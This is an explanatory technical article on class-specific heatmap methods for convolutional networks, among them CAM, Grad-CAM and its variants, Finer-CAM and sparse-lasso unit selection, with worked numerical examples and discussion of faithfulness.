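# Class-specific heatmaps for convolutional networks built from interpreted features

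## Class-specific heatmaps and the question they leave open

An image classifier assigns a label, such as "tabby cat" or "living room", to a photograph. Convolutional neural networks have been the main image classifiers for over a decade, although newer designs have replaced them in some uses. They output a label without an explanation. The usual remedy is a heatmap, an image-sized map that shows how strongly each location counts as evidence. A class-specific heatmap shows the evidence for one label at a time.

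A class-specific heatmap shows where the evidence for a label lies, but not what that evidence is. A bright patch over a bird's head could mean that the colour of the eye determined the label, or the shape of the beak, or both. A family of methods, many of whose founding works date from 2016 to 2019, tries to identify the evidence by finding features inside the network, connecting them to the label, and drawing a separate heatmap for each feature.

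### From pixels to a class score

A photograph reaches the network as a grid of numbers. The first convolutional layer slides a set of filters across that grid. Each filter is a block of weights, often only a few pixels wide. At each position, the layer multiplies the filter's weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products. The total is high where the picture matches the filter's pattern. One filter's totals across all positions form an activation map, and the layer's output is a stack of these maps, one per filter.

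The network learns these patterns during training, which gradually adjusts the weights over a large collection of labelled photographs. The ImageNet competition set, which many papers in this field use, has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. After training, one filter may respond to vertical edges, another to fur, and a third to something we have no convenient word for.

Each later layer takes the activation maps of the layer before it as input. Pooling layers between them shrink the maps, for instance by keeping only the highest value in each small block. Stacking layers and pooling both widen the receptive field, the patch of the original photograph that can affect one cell of an activation map. In the first layer that patch is a few pixels across, enough for an edge or a colour. In a late layer it may cover much of the photograph, and filters there can respond to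 eyes, wheels or whole heads.

Some networks also have fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives every output of the previous layer, so the outputs no longer form a grid. A "unit" is either one filter of a convolutional layer or one neuron of a fully connected layer. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, expected each convolutional unit to respond to some visual pattern within its receptive field. If so, a unit's activation map shows where in the photograph its pattern appears.

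The end of the network turns these maps into a label. In the networks that Zhou and colleagues built, the last convolutional layer has 1,024 units, and in two of those networks each unit's activation map is a 14 by 14 grid. Global average pooling replaces each map with its mean, which leaves 1,024 numbers. For each class, a final linear layer multiplies these numbers by that class's weights and adds the results to get the class score. A last step converts the scores into probabilities, and the class with the highest score supplies the label.

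If a unit responds to whiskers, training will probably give it a large weight for "cat" and a small or negative weight for "airport". In the simplest sense, these weights show how much the feature counts for each class, but only because the network computes each class score by averaging every unit's map and taking a weighted sum of the averages. Older designs such as AlexNet and VGG first pass the maps through several fully connected layers, which makes the connection between a unit and a class score much harder to identify.

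### One photograph, two maps

A photograph can contain evidence for more than one class. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses a picture of a cat and a dog side by side and draws heatmaps for two of the network's classes, "tiger cat" and "boxer". A useful "tiger cat" map should mark the cat but not the dog, and the "boxer" map should do the reverse. A heatmap is class-discriminative if it shows the evidence for one class and changes when the user asks about another.

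Guided backpropagation, an earlier technique that sends a modified gradient from the output back to the pixels, fails this test. It gave crisp outlines of both animals whichever class Selvaraju and colleagues chose, and the two maps were nearly identical. Their own method, Grad-CAM, and the older class activation mapping (CAM) of Zhou and colleagues combine activation maps using weights that depend on the class, and their maps change with the class. The two classes need not be separate objects. For one photograph of a domed building, the CAM heatmap for "dome" covers the rounded upper part, and the heatmap for "palace" covers the flat part below.

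A heatmap that starts as a 14 by 14 grid is blurry when enlarged to the size of the photograph. Selvaraju and colleagues still used the last convolutional layers because they expected these to offer the best compromise between meaning and location. Earlier layers respond to simpler patterns, and fully connected layers discard position. The researchers also conceded that the blurry map shows where the cat is without making clear why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular. To bring out the stripes and pointed ears, they multiplied the map by the sharp output of guided backpropagation. A viewer still has to notice the stripes and guess that they mattered.

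Work on class-specific heatmaps has grown much since then. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, reviewed 57 papers that propose, refine or analyse such maps, including versions for transformers, a newer type of network that works on image patches. They state that a heatmap is not a complete explanation of a network. Grad-CAM is still widely used. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) lists it as a common research tool for tasks such as locating metastases in tissue images, and warns that it may highlight background or imaging artifacts.

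That warning may mean that the map misrepresents the network, or that it accurately shows a network relying on an artifact. Eshghi and colleagues similarly note that a faithful map can reveal an unwanted shortcut. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the network computes, and neat-looking maps do not guarantee it. A pathologist who sees a bright patch on empty background would want to know what the network responds to there, and the patch alone does not show that.

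### Same place, different evidence

Even sharp heatmaps from good networks can have this difficulty. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) shows a heatmap for a photograph of a northern flicker, a North American woodpecker. The map marks the bird's head, especially its black eye and a red stripe, but it doesn't show whether the colour or shape of these parts mattered, or how much either mattered compared with the feathers. Comparing it with heatmaps for other bird species helped little, because almost all of them also marked the head or upper body.

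Their second example is a network that estimates age from faces. It placed three people in three different age groups, and each heatmap marked the region around the eyes. The heatmaps alone don't show that the network relied on different features each time: large irises and round eyes for the small child, more visible white of the eye and clearer eyebrows for the young adult, and heavy wrinkles for the person over sixty.

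According to Achtibat and colleagues, this happens because a single heatmap adds together many processes inside the network that use the same pixels for different purposes. A sharper map would not separate these processes. *CE-FAM* (2025), which proposes heatmaps with concept labels, likewise criticizes older techniques, whether based on gradients, activation maps or covering parts of the image, for highlighting regions but leaving users to work out what the pixels mean.

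### Interpretation and explanation

*Visual Explanation by Interpretation* (Oramas, Wang and Tuytelaars, 2017; published at ICLR 2019) distinguishes interpretation from explanation, two tasks that are easily confused. Interpretation means finding out what a trained network has learned, independent of any one image, such as that it has a unit for spotted fur. Explanation means showing why the network gave a particular output for a particular image, such as that it labelled a photograph a leopard because of the spotted fur on the left.

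The vocabulary is not settled. In *FICNN*, Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas (2023) formally define "interpretation" and "explanation" along the same lines, and complain that other surveys use the two words interchangeably or speak instead of "global" and "local" explanation, where "global" usually corresponds to interpretation and "local" to explanation.

Oramas and colleagues describe two common routes to interpretation. One is to look at visualizations of the filters and judge by eye what each responds to. This brings in the observer's bias, and becomes exhausting in a deep network with thousands of filters. The other is to compare every filter's activation maps with a set of photographs in which people have outlined objects, parts and materials pixel by pixel. That is more objective, but it can find only the concepts that somebody has outlined, and new outlines are expensive. (A concept, in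 this literature, is a property that a person can recognize and usually name, such as "striped" or "sofa".)

Even a perfect list of the features a network could use would not show which ones it used for a given photograph. The "black eyes" feature that helped to identify the flicker, for example, also occurs in pictures of cats and dogs. A strong response does not prove that a feature mattered, either. Achtibat and colleagues found that the photographs to which a unit responds most strongly are not always those in which the network uses it most.

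A heatmap marks a region as relevant to a decision but doesn't show what the network recognized there. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) warns of the opposite problem: if users learn only that a concept was active, they may invent a location for it. A person who sees a cat's whiskers in the picture may assume they were the cause, although the whiskers were not part of the explanation.

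Naming a piece of evidence without showing where it is in the image therefore also misleads. In *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) describe the same division as one between heatmaps and dictionaries of concepts. They aim to give each piece of evidence a name, a heatmap and a contribution, which is the share of the class score that the method credits to one feature.

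### Three steps: find, link, draw

The methods that combine the two tasks differ a good deal in technique, but they all find features inside the network, link those features to a class, and draw the linked features in the image.

The features sought in the first step may be single units or directions in activation space. At any one place in an image, the responses of all the units in a layer form a list of numbers, which is a point in a space with one dimension for each unit. A property such as "striped" may appear as a characteristic mixture of many units' responses rather than as the response of a single unit. A concept vector is a direction in this space that represents such a property. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) relies on this idea, called the linear representation hypothesis, to measure how strongly each concept is present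 in an image. A unit or direction is an interpreted feature once labels, examples or visualizations have established its meaning.

The second step decides which features count for the class, and by how much. There are five main ways of making the link:

- Oramas and colleagues fit a sparse linear model, which predicts each class from the responses of the network's units and gives a weight to only a few of them.
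- Zhou and colleagues decompose the final layer's weights for a class into concept vectors, so that "living room" becomes wall, sofa, table and some others, plus a residual that the chosen concepts do not account for.
- Achtibat and colleagues trace relevance backward, sharing out the class score layer by layer and keeping only the part that flows through a chosen unit.
- TCAV, a method from 2018 that Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas summarize, measures sensitivity: it shifts a layer's activations along a concept vector and records the change in the class score.
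- Masking removes a unit or concept inside the network and measures how far the class score falls.

The third step shows where in the photograph each linked feature is present. The simplest way is to enlarge the unit's activation map, though there are more precise methods. The choice of layer also matters here. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) reports that earlier layers give finer maps because their receptive fields are smaller, but that a concept as complex as "car" is hard to find in them.

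The result is usually class-discriminative because of the link. In *Visual-TCAV*, a concept's map is the same for every class, and only its contribution changes. In one example, a network mistook an ox for a dalmatian, largely because of the concept "spotted". The spots are in the same place for either label, but they may count heavily for "dalmatian" and hardly at all for "ox". Backward relevance is an exception because it starts from the score of the chosen class, so the map itself can change with the class.

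The five links are not interchangeable, even where they use the same features. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) points out that decomposition and TCAV obtain their concept vectors in the same way, by training a linear classifier to separate examples with the concept from examples without it. Decomposition then expresses the class weights in terms of these vectors, which divides up a score the network has already computed. TCAV uses the vectors to test how the prediction responds to a small change in the activations. A feature can supply much of a score without being the one to which the score is most sensitive.

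A sparse model is further removed from the network's own computation. It finds units whose responses correlate with a class across many photographs, so it might give weight to a unit that later layers barely use. Oramas and colleagues therefore also tested the selected filters by masking them, which meant setting them to zero and measuring how the network's accuracy changed. Masking comes closest to a direct test of whether the network uses the filters, although it may put the network in a state that never occurred in training.

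## Heatmaps computed from the class score: CAM, Grad-CAM and their variants

CAM and most of its variants multiply each unit's activation map by a weight for the chosen class, add up the weighted maps, and enlarge the total to the size of the photograph. They differ mainly in how they obtain the weights. CAM, the oldest of them, uses weights that are already in the network, and its heatmap follows from the class score by simple algebra.

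### CAM: spreading the class score over the image

CAM needs a network that ends with global average pooling and a single linear layer. If A₁, A₂ and so on are the activation maps of the last convolutional layer, and w₁, w₂ and so on are the linear layer's weights for one class, the class score S is:

S = w₁ × mean(A₁) + w₂ × mean(A₂) + …

Averaging a map and multiplying it by a number can happen in either order. The same score therefore results from weighting the maps first, adding them cell by cell, and averaging at the end:

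S = mean(w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …)

The grid inside the brackets is the CAM heatmap, and the mean of its cells is the class score. Zhou and colleagues (2016) used a sum instead of the mean, which changes the scale but not the pattern. They also set the linear layer's bias, a constant added to each score, to zero.

A network with two units and two classes is enough to show the arithmetic. Each map below is a 2×2 grid, written with a slash between the rows.

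| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation map | 4, 0 / 0, 0 | 0, 0 / 0, 8 | |
| Mean | 1 | 2 | |
| Weight for "cat" | 1 | 0.25 | 1 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 |
| Weight for "dog" | 0 | 1 | 0 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 2 |

The "cat" heatmap is 1 × A₁ + 0.25 × A₂, which gives (4, 0 / 0, 2). The "dog" heatmap is (0, 0 / 0, 8). Their means are 1.5 and 2, the two class scores, so the network chooses "dog". The top left corner is evidence for "cat" only. The bottom right corner is evidence for both classes, but it is four times as strong for "dog".

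Display software usually rescales each heatmap so that its highest cell is 1. The peaks of 4 and 8 then look equally bright, and a viewer can't tell which class had the stronger evidence. Eshghi and colleagues describe a newer variant, CAPE, that reformulates CAM so that viewers can compare a region's contributions to different classes.

The same weights also link individual units to classes. Zhou and colleagues ranked the units of the last convolutional layer by their weight for a class and called the highest-ranked ones "class-specific units". To see what each unit detected, they collected the photographs that activated it most strongly and cut out the patches responsible. In a network trained to recognize scenes, the top units for "living room" detected sofas, tables and fireplaces, and those for "classroom" detected blackboards, chairs and tables. In a network trained on ImageNet, units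 for dog faces and body fur ranked high for "Lakeland terrier". Zhou and colleagues compared the network to a bag of words, with each unit as a word.

This was an early version of the find-and-link procedure, but it described a class rather than a photograph. The researchers also named the units by looking at patches, and showed only the top three units for three classes in each network.

In another experiment, they came close to producing a heatmap for a named concept. They trained a linear classifier on the pooled features to distinguish photographs whose captions contained a short phrase from randomly chosen photographs whose captions did not. They then used the classifier's weights to draw a CAM heatmap for the phrase. The heatmap shows where the concept is in the photograph, but not whether it affected any class score.

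Training with global average pooling also encourages a network to find the whole object, because every part it detects raises the class score. Maximum pooling keeps only a map's highest value, so a network can get a high score from one distinctive part. Zhou and colleagues trained otherwise similar networks with each kind of pooling. The networks classified images about equally well, but the one with average pooling located objects better.

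### Grad-CAM: gradients in place of weights

Many networks of the time did not have the final layers that CAM requires, so Zhou and colleagues removed the fully connected layers from AlexNet and VGG, added a new convolutional layer, and trained the networks further. For most networks, accuracy fell by one or two percentage points. AlexNet's top-1 error rate rose more, from 42.6% to 51.1%, and the researchers added two more convolutional layers to bring it down to 44.9%.

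Grad-CAM works on the original network. Selvaraju and colleagues replaced the missing weights with gradients. The gradient of a class score at one cell of an activation map is the rate at which the score would change if that cell's activation rose slightly. Backpropagation, the procedure that networks already use in training, computes this for every cell at once. Averaging the gradients over a unit's map gives the unit's weight:

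αₖ = mean of the gradient of S over all cells of Aₖ

Heatmap = ReLU(α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Selvaraju and colleagues added it to keep only evidence for the class, and expected negative cells to belong to other classes in the photograph. Without it, the heatmaps located objects much less accurately.

In a pooled network, Grad-CAM gives the same heatmap as CAM after rescaling. In the two-unit network, raising any one cell of A₁ by a small amount raises the map's mean by a quarter of that amount, because the map has four cells. The "cat" score rises by the same quarter, since the weight is 1. The gradient is therefore 0.25 in every cell, and so is the average. For A₂, whose weight is 0.25, the average is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. The Grad-CAM heatmap for "cat" is (1, 0 / 0, 0.5), a quarter of the CAM heatmap. The ReLU changes nothing here because no cell is negative.

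In a network with several fully connected layers, the gradients are only an approximation, because they measure the effect of a slight change in the current activations, while the heatmap multiplies them by the whole activation. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore call the weight a "partial linearization" of the layers above.

Grad-CAM works with any output that has a gradient, including a word in a caption or the answer to a question. When it was applied to a network that answers questions about images, using a question about the colour of a fire hydrant, the heatmap highlighted the red lower part for the answer "red" and the yellow cap for "yellow". Reversing the sign of the gradients produces a map of the evidence against a class, which shows regions whose removal would make the network more confident in that class.

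The researchers also altered an image imperceptibly so that the network gave "airliner" a probability above 99.99%. Grad-CAM's heatmaps for the cat and dog classes still located both animals, which the researchers took as a sign of robustness. The result also shows that a heatmap reveals little about the strength of the evidence for a class, since the network gave "tiger cat" a probability of almost zero.

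In a more practical test, the researchers trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses. Heatmaps on its mistakes marked faces and hairstyles, and the researchers suspected that it had learned a gender stereotype. To check, they counted the training photographs and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they balanced the set, accuracy on new photographs rose from 82% to 90%. The heatmaps helped them find the bias, but they had supplied the idea of gender themselves.

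Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM heatmap by the output of guided backpropagation, so only pixels that are bright in both stay bright. The fine detail that guided backpropagation adds deserves some suspicion. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, cite experiments by Adebayo and colleagues in which guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced convincing images even after the network's weights were randomized. Plain Grad-CAM passed the same test.

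### Two objections to averaging the gradients

Grad-CAM gives each unit one weight for the whole photograph. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) objected in *Grad-CAM++* that averaging the gradient favours units that respond over a large area. In their example, three units detect different parts of an object and respond in 15, 4 and 2 cells of their 80-cell maps. The gradient is 1 in those cells and 0 elsewhere, so Grad-CAM gives the units weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, and the smaller parts almost disappear from the heatmap. The same can happen when a photograph contains several dogs in different poses and a different unit responds to each.

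Grad-CAM++ multiplies the gradient at each cell by a coefficient for that cell, then sums the results. In the illustration, dividing each gradient by the total for its map would give all three units a weight of 1. For real networks, the researchers derived a general formula for the coefficients and discarded negative gradients.

Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, found errors in the derivation of Grad-CAM++. The derivation starts from one equation per class with far more unknowns than equations, so infinitely many sets of coefficients would satisfy it. It also treats the coefficients as constants, although they depend on the activations. In the version that most software uses, each coefficient equals 1 / (2 + the map's total activation × the gradient at that cell). In the illustration, this gives the three units weights of about 0.88,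 0.67 and 0.5, which partly corrects for area.

In a real network, the correction almost disappears. When Lerma and Lucas ran VGG16 on 10,000 photographs, the product of total activation and gradient was usually tiny compared with 2, so most coefficients were close to one half. A few were unstable, including one near minus 1.4 million. If every coefficient is one half, the units in the illustration get weights of 7.5, 2 and 1, the same proportions as in Grad-CAM.

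They concluded that Grad-CAM++ is in practice Grad-CAM without the negative gradients, and suggested that this explains its better results in published comparisons. The original experiments support this, since Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that performance dropped considerably when they put the negative gradients back. In a pooled network, discarding negative gradients sets every negative class weight to zero. A unit that detects dogs could then no longer lower the "cat" heatmap's values where it responds.

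Draelos and Carin raised a different objection, that averaging can hide differences between gradients. Suppose a unit's map has two cells with activations (4, 4) and gradients (1, −1). The gradients average to 0, so Grad-CAM gives the unit no weight and its map adds nothing to the heatmap. Their alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by the gradient at the same cell before summing over units. Here it gives (4, −4), meaning that the left cell raised the class score and the right cell lowered it.

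Averaging the gradients can also make Grad-CAM highlight the wrong place. If two cells have activations (0, 4) and gradients (3, −1), the average gradient is 1, so Grad-CAM gives the second cell a value of 4. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient gives that cell −4, because activation there lowers the class score.

These products are exact in a network whose last convolutional layer feeds straight into a single fully connected layer. Such a network has a separate weight for every cell of every map, and that weight is the gradient. The class score is the sum of the products plus a constant, so HiResCAM shows the terms of that sum. In a pooled network, such as ResNet, GoogLeNet or DenseNet, all cells of a map have the same gradient, and CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical heatmaps at the last convolutional layer. In networks with more than one fully connected layer, such as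 the original VGG, neither Grad-CAM nor HiResCAM has any guarantee.

Draelos and Carin therefore had to build versions of ResNet and DenseNet without pooling to compare the two methods. They measured an error of zero for HiResCAM in every class, but this follows from the algebra, so their comparison of the maps' appearance is more informative. For most of 20 classes, online workers judged the Grad-CAM heatmaps bigger, rounder and more focused on the labelled object.

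Draelos and Carin argue that a heatmap's overlap with the object cannot measure its faithfulness, because if a network recognizes boats by the water around them, the heatmap should mark the water. In their examples from a network that detects abnormalities in chest scans, HiResCAM marked the lungs for two lung findings, while Grad-CAM marked the heart and the body wall.

### Weights without gradients

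Gradients can also shrink almost to zero in parts of a network where a larger change would still affect the output, a problem known as saturation. Some software for running trained networks does not support gradients, according to *Overview of Class Activation Maps for Visualization Explainability* (Pham, 2023).

In *Score-CAM*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) added a third complaint, which they called false confidence. They took three activation maps from one photograph and, for each map, kept only the region of the photograph that it highlighted. The map with the highest Grad-CAM weight, which covered an animal's head, raised the class score the least.

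Score-CAM weights each unit's activation map by testing how the areas it highlights affect the class score. It enlarges the map to the size of the photograph, rescales the values to run from 0 to 1, and multiplies the photograph by the result, which darkens areas where the unit did not respond. The network then classifies the masked photograph, and Score-CAM records how much higher the class score is than for a blank image. A softmax, the function that also turns class scores into probabilities, converts these increases into weights. The heatmap is the weighted sum of the maps, as in CAM.

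Wang and colleagues needed the softmax for their "tiger cat" heatmap to separate the cat from the dog in a photograph of both. When they used the raw scores, the heatmap covered both animals.

Score-CAM measures the effect of a region of the photograph rather than the effect of the unit that responded there. The mask keeps everything in the region, including patterns that other units detect. If one unit responds to the colour of an eye and another to its shape, and their maps have the same outline, both produce the same mask and receive the same weight, even if the network relied on only one of them.

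Ablation-CAM sets one unit's activation map to zero inside the network, leaves the others unchanged, and measures how much the class score falls. *Cluster-CAM* (2023) gives the unit's weight as this fall divided by the original score. In the two-unit network, removing unit 1 lowers the "cat" score from 1.5 to 0.5, so its weight is two thirds. Removing unit 2 lowers the score from 1.5 to 1, so its weight is one third.

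Those fractions are the units' contributions to the class score, which makes Ablation-CAM a forerunner of the methods that link features to classes by masking. They are less straightforward as heatmap weights, because each fraction already reflects how strongly the unit responded. Ablation-CAM then multiplies it by the unit's map, so the strength of the response counts twice. In the example, Ablation-CAM gives both corners about 2.7, while CAM gives them 4 and 2. So even in the simplest kind of network, the two methods can rank parts of a photograph differently.

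Both methods are slow. *CF-CAM* (2025) states that Ablation-CAM runs the network once for every unit, plus once for the unaltered photograph. For a layer with 1,024 units, that is 1,025 runs, whereas Grad-CAM needs one forward run and part of a backward run.

Several later variants try to reduce this computation. According to Eshghi and colleagues, Ablation-CAM++ removes units in groups, and Cluster-CAM sorts similar maps into clusters and tests the clusters. Pham explains that Recipro-CAM keeps one position of the grid at a time, across all units, masks the rest, and uses the resulting class score as the heatmap's value at that position. A 14 by 14 grid therefore needs 196 tests, however many units the layer has. Recipro-CAM never measures an individual unit, which is a drawback for anyone interested in features.

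Eigen-CAM's heatmap shows the dominant pattern across all the activation maps. The method uses neither the class score nor its gradient, so the heatmap is not specific to any class.

People still use these methods side by side. *Using deep learning for predicting cleansing quality of colon capsule endoscopy images* (2026), a medical imaging study, applied Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Eigen-CAM and Ablation-CAM to the same network, along with a control that weights the maps at random. The methods' scores differed on the two photographs for which the paper shows them, and Grad-CAM scored highest, but two photographs are far too few to rank the methods.

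### Comparing similar classes

Most of this work tries to improve the weights for a single class. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Finer-CAM* that the problem is explaining one class at a time. Their example is the blue grosbeak, which resembles another blue bird, the grandala, and differs from it mainly in wing colour. Because both have blue bodies, a network gives the two classes similar weights, and their Grad-CAM heatmaps are almost identical. The heatmap for "blue grosbeak" correctly highlights the blue body, which raises that class's score, but it doesn't show why the network preferred that label to "grandala".

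Finer-CAM explains the difference between two class scores. For each unit it takes the weight for the target class and subtracts a fraction of the weight for a similar class:

Finer-CAM weight = weight for the target class − γ × weight for the similar class

γ controls the strength of the comparison, and Zhang and colleagues normally set it to 0.6. When γ is 0, the result is an ordinary Grad-CAM heatmap. In the two-unit network, comparing "cat" with "dog" gives unit 1 a weight of 1 − 0.6 × 0 = 1, and unit 2 a weight of 0.25 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.35. The weighted sum is (4, 0 / 0, −2.8), and the ReLU turns it into (4, 0 / 0, 0). The bottom right corner, which supported both classes but "dog" more strongly, is no longer highlighted in the heatmap for "cat".

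The method needs only the similar class's score, not a photograph of that class. By default it compares the target with the three most similar classes and averages the results before the ReLU. The subtraction must also come before the ReLU, because the ReLU removes the heatmap's negative values. The same change works with Score-CAM and with Layer-CAM, another gradient-based method.

Zhang and colleagues tested Finer-CAM on image collections of birds, cars, aircraft and fish in which many classes look alike. Hiding the pixels that Finer-CAM marked most strongly reduced the network's confidence in the target class, relative to the most similar class, more than hiding those marked by the ordinary versions. This measure closely matches what Finer-CAM is designed to find, so the result supports the claim about distinguishing details but does not show that the method is better for every purpose.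 A user who wants to see everything that counted towards "blue grosbeak" would still need a map that includes the body.

Zhang and colleagues also applied the method to CLIP, a system trained to match images with text, where a phrase can take the place of a class. The heatmap comparing "red epaulets" with "bird" marked a bird's red shoulder patches more precisely than the heatmap for "red epaulets" alone. If this heatmap covers the same area as the one that separates two species, they conclude that the classifier recognized the right trait. That inference is plausible but not certain, because two heatmaps can cover the same shoulder while one reflects its colour and the other its outline.

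### The sum that hides the features

That uncertainty remains because even Finer-CAM adds the units together before producing the heatmap. Suppose one cell of a heatmap has the value 6. A single unit may have supplied all of it, two units may have supplied 3 each, or one unit may have added 10 while another subtracted 4. The heatmap looks the same in every case. Better weights change the total at each cell, but the separate amounts still cannot be recovered from it.

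Those amounts are easy to obtain in a pooled network because each term of the sum is itself a heatmap. In the two-unit network, the "cat" heatmap (4, 0 / 0, 2) is the sum of (4, 0 / 0, 0) from unit 1 and (0, 0 / 0, 2) from unit 2. Their means, 1 and 0.5, are the units' contributions to the score of 1.5. HiResCAM allows the same separation in a network with one fully connected layer.

But a real layer has hundreds of such terms, and most of them have no name. Draelos and Carin drew some of them separately for one photograph to show where Grad-CAM's arithmetic goes wrong. They showed only 14 of their network's 512 units to keep the figure readable.

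## Selecting the units that predict a class with a sparse linear model

Few viewers would look through a separate heatmap for each of 512 units, so a method that works with individual units has to choose a few of them. Oramas and colleagues choose them by fitting a sparse linear model to the responses of a trained network. A limit on the model's weights pushes most of them to zero, and the units with nonzero weights are selected for the class.

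The researchers assumed that only a small subset of a network's filters matters for its task. They adapted their procedure from a 2015 method by Escorcia and colleagues, which predicted visual attributes from unit responses and therefore needed photographs with attribute labels. In *Interpreting and Explaining Deep Models Visually*, a two-page summary of the method, Oramas, Wang and Tuytelaars (2019) stress that their version reuses the network's own training data. Those photographs already have class labels, so no new labeling is needed, but the selected units come without names.

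### One number per unit

The linear model needs one number from each unit, but a convolutional unit produces a grid. Oramas and colleagues take the L2 norm of the grid: they square every cell, add the squares and take the square root of the sum. In the two-unit network used earlier to illustrate CAM, the activation maps (4, 0 / 0, 0) and (0, 0 / 0, 8) have norms of 4 and 8.

The norm discards position, as the mean does in global average pooling, but it is larger when the response is concentrated in fewer cells. A map with a single cell of 4 and a map with four cells of 1 have the same mean, but their norms are 4 and 2.

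The next step divides each norm by the total for its layer, so the two units above get 4/12 and 8/12, or about 0.33 and 0.67. This L1 normalization compensates for the different numbers of units in different layers. It also means the model works with each unit's share of its layer's response, which would stay the same if every activation in the layer doubled.

Finally, the researchers join the lists from all but the final layers into one long list per photograph. For VGG-F, their network for ImageNet, they leave out the last two layers. If the list included the class scores, the linear model could predict "leopard" from the "leopard" score, which would explain nothing.

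### Fitting the labels within a limit

Suppose the network has m units and there are N training photographs and C classes. The responses form a matrix X with m rows and N columns. The labels form a matrix L with C rows and N columns, which has a 1 where a photograph belongs to a class and a 0 elsewhere. The unknown is W, which has one column of m weights, wⱼ, for each class j. Oramas and colleagues solve:

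W* = argmin ‖XᵀW − Lᵀ‖², subject to ‖wⱼ‖₁ ≤ μ for every class j

Each entry of XᵀW is the predicted label for one photograph and one class, found by multiplying each of the photograph's responses by the class's weight for it and adding the results. The first part of the formula sums the squared differences between the predicted and true labels. The second part limits the sum of the absolute values of each class's weights to μ. The researchers call this a μ-lasso problem, after the lasso, a standard statistical technique for fitting a model with few nonzero weights.

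Without the limit, the fit would normally spread weight over almost every unit. The limit means that a larger weight for one unit leaves less for the others, so the best fit puts weight on the units that reduce the error most for a given amount of weight and sets many of the others to exactly zero. The method can therefore handle networks that have more units than there are training photographs, where many different sets of weights would otherwise fit perfectly.

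A larger μ selects more units. Oramas and colleagues found that the additional units are more specialized and help with unusual members of a class. They set μ to 10, a fairly low value, to save computation and get a small set of units that apply to the class in general. They also reported that low values of μ already gave good results when they used the weighted sums alone to separate each class from the rest.

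The fit produces one list of weights per class, which works best if a class has a common set of features. *NeuCEPT* (2022), a method for finding critical neurons, instead starts from the hypothesis that a network can reach the same label through different mechanisms. Its example is two networks that label handwritten digits as even or odd. Their predictions were very similar, but in the last layer one network grouped the images more distinctly by digit, so its "even" class contained several clusters. A low μ could leave out units that matter for only one such cluster.

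### From a class to a photograph

Each class has its own weights, which are the same for every photograph. To explain one prediction, Oramas and colleagues run the photograph through the network, compute its list of responses in the same way, and multiply each response by that unit's weight for the predicted class. They keep the units with the largest products and use a deconvolution-based method to draw a heatmap for each one.

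The following example uses three units:

| | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to the photograph | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Weight for the predicted class | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Product | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |

Unit A ranks first because unit C, despite having a larger weight than unit A, hardly responded to this photograph. Unit B responded twice as strongly as unit C, but its weight for the class is zero. The absolute weights add up to 6, within the limit of 10.

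The products add up to 0.8, which is the linear model's estimate of a label whose true value is 0 or 1. The 0.6 for unit A is part of that estimate, not part of the network's class score, which might be 3 or 30. In CAM, the corresponding products are contributions to the class score.

Choosing the largest products also leaves out negative evidence. The responses are norms, so they can't be negative, but the weights can. Suppose a unit that detects water has a weight of −3 for "leopard" and a response of 0.2. Its product is −0.6, as far from zero as unit A's, yet it ranks below a unit that didn't respond at all. A viewer would see the spots that supported "leopard" but not the water that counted against it. Ranking the products by absolute value would include such units, but the display would need to mark them as opposing the class.

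Some heatmaps do show evidence about what is missing from an image. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, some marked empty areas, which Oramas and colleagues interpret as gaps that distinguish a "2" from a "0", or a "6" from a "4". The gap is typical of the digit, so the unit that responds to it can have a positive weight.

The choice of units depends on the class because the weights do. The researchers checked this by generating explanations for classes that the network had not predicted. For a photograph of a tabby cat, the explanation for "jaguar" highlighted only features that the two classes share. They showed a few examples but did not measure the effect. A unit's own heatmap doesn't change with the class, so a unit selected for both "tabby" and "jaguar" would mark the same pixels in both explanations.

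### Average images

To find out what a selected unit responds to, Oramas and colleagues average the 100 image patches that produce its highest responses. They crop each patch from a photograph around the place where the unit responded most strongly, and match the crop to the size of the unit's receptive field. A pattern that appears in the same position in most of the patches remains visible in the average, while the rest blurs.

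For a network trained on 13 kinds of cat, some average images showed the dark head of a Siamese, the nose and mouth of a cougar, or the fluffy white body of a Persian. Others showed the fur patterns of jaguars, leopards and tigers. Some showed only background colours, which suggests that the surroundings also helped to predict the class.

Fashion144k, a set of fashion photographs, is a less obvious case. The network had to identify which of 12 cities each photograph came from. Some average images showed green, blue, red or beige, and others showed covered or bare legs. Several showed upper bodies, some with long dark hair and others with short or light hair. One city's units responded to horizontal black and white gradients, which Oramas and colleagues connect with a local habit of wearing dark clothes.

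In an earlier study, the network had performed this task better than people did. Based on the average images, the researchers believe it did so because it uses clothing, hair and background. The images show that this information was available inside the network, but not whether people used it too, so this explanation for the network's advantage remains a guess.

Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas note that an average also brings out what the patches have in common, whereas the usual display of a few top patches shows only what produced the highest responses. But if a unit responds to two unrelated patterns, the average would blend them and might look like neither.

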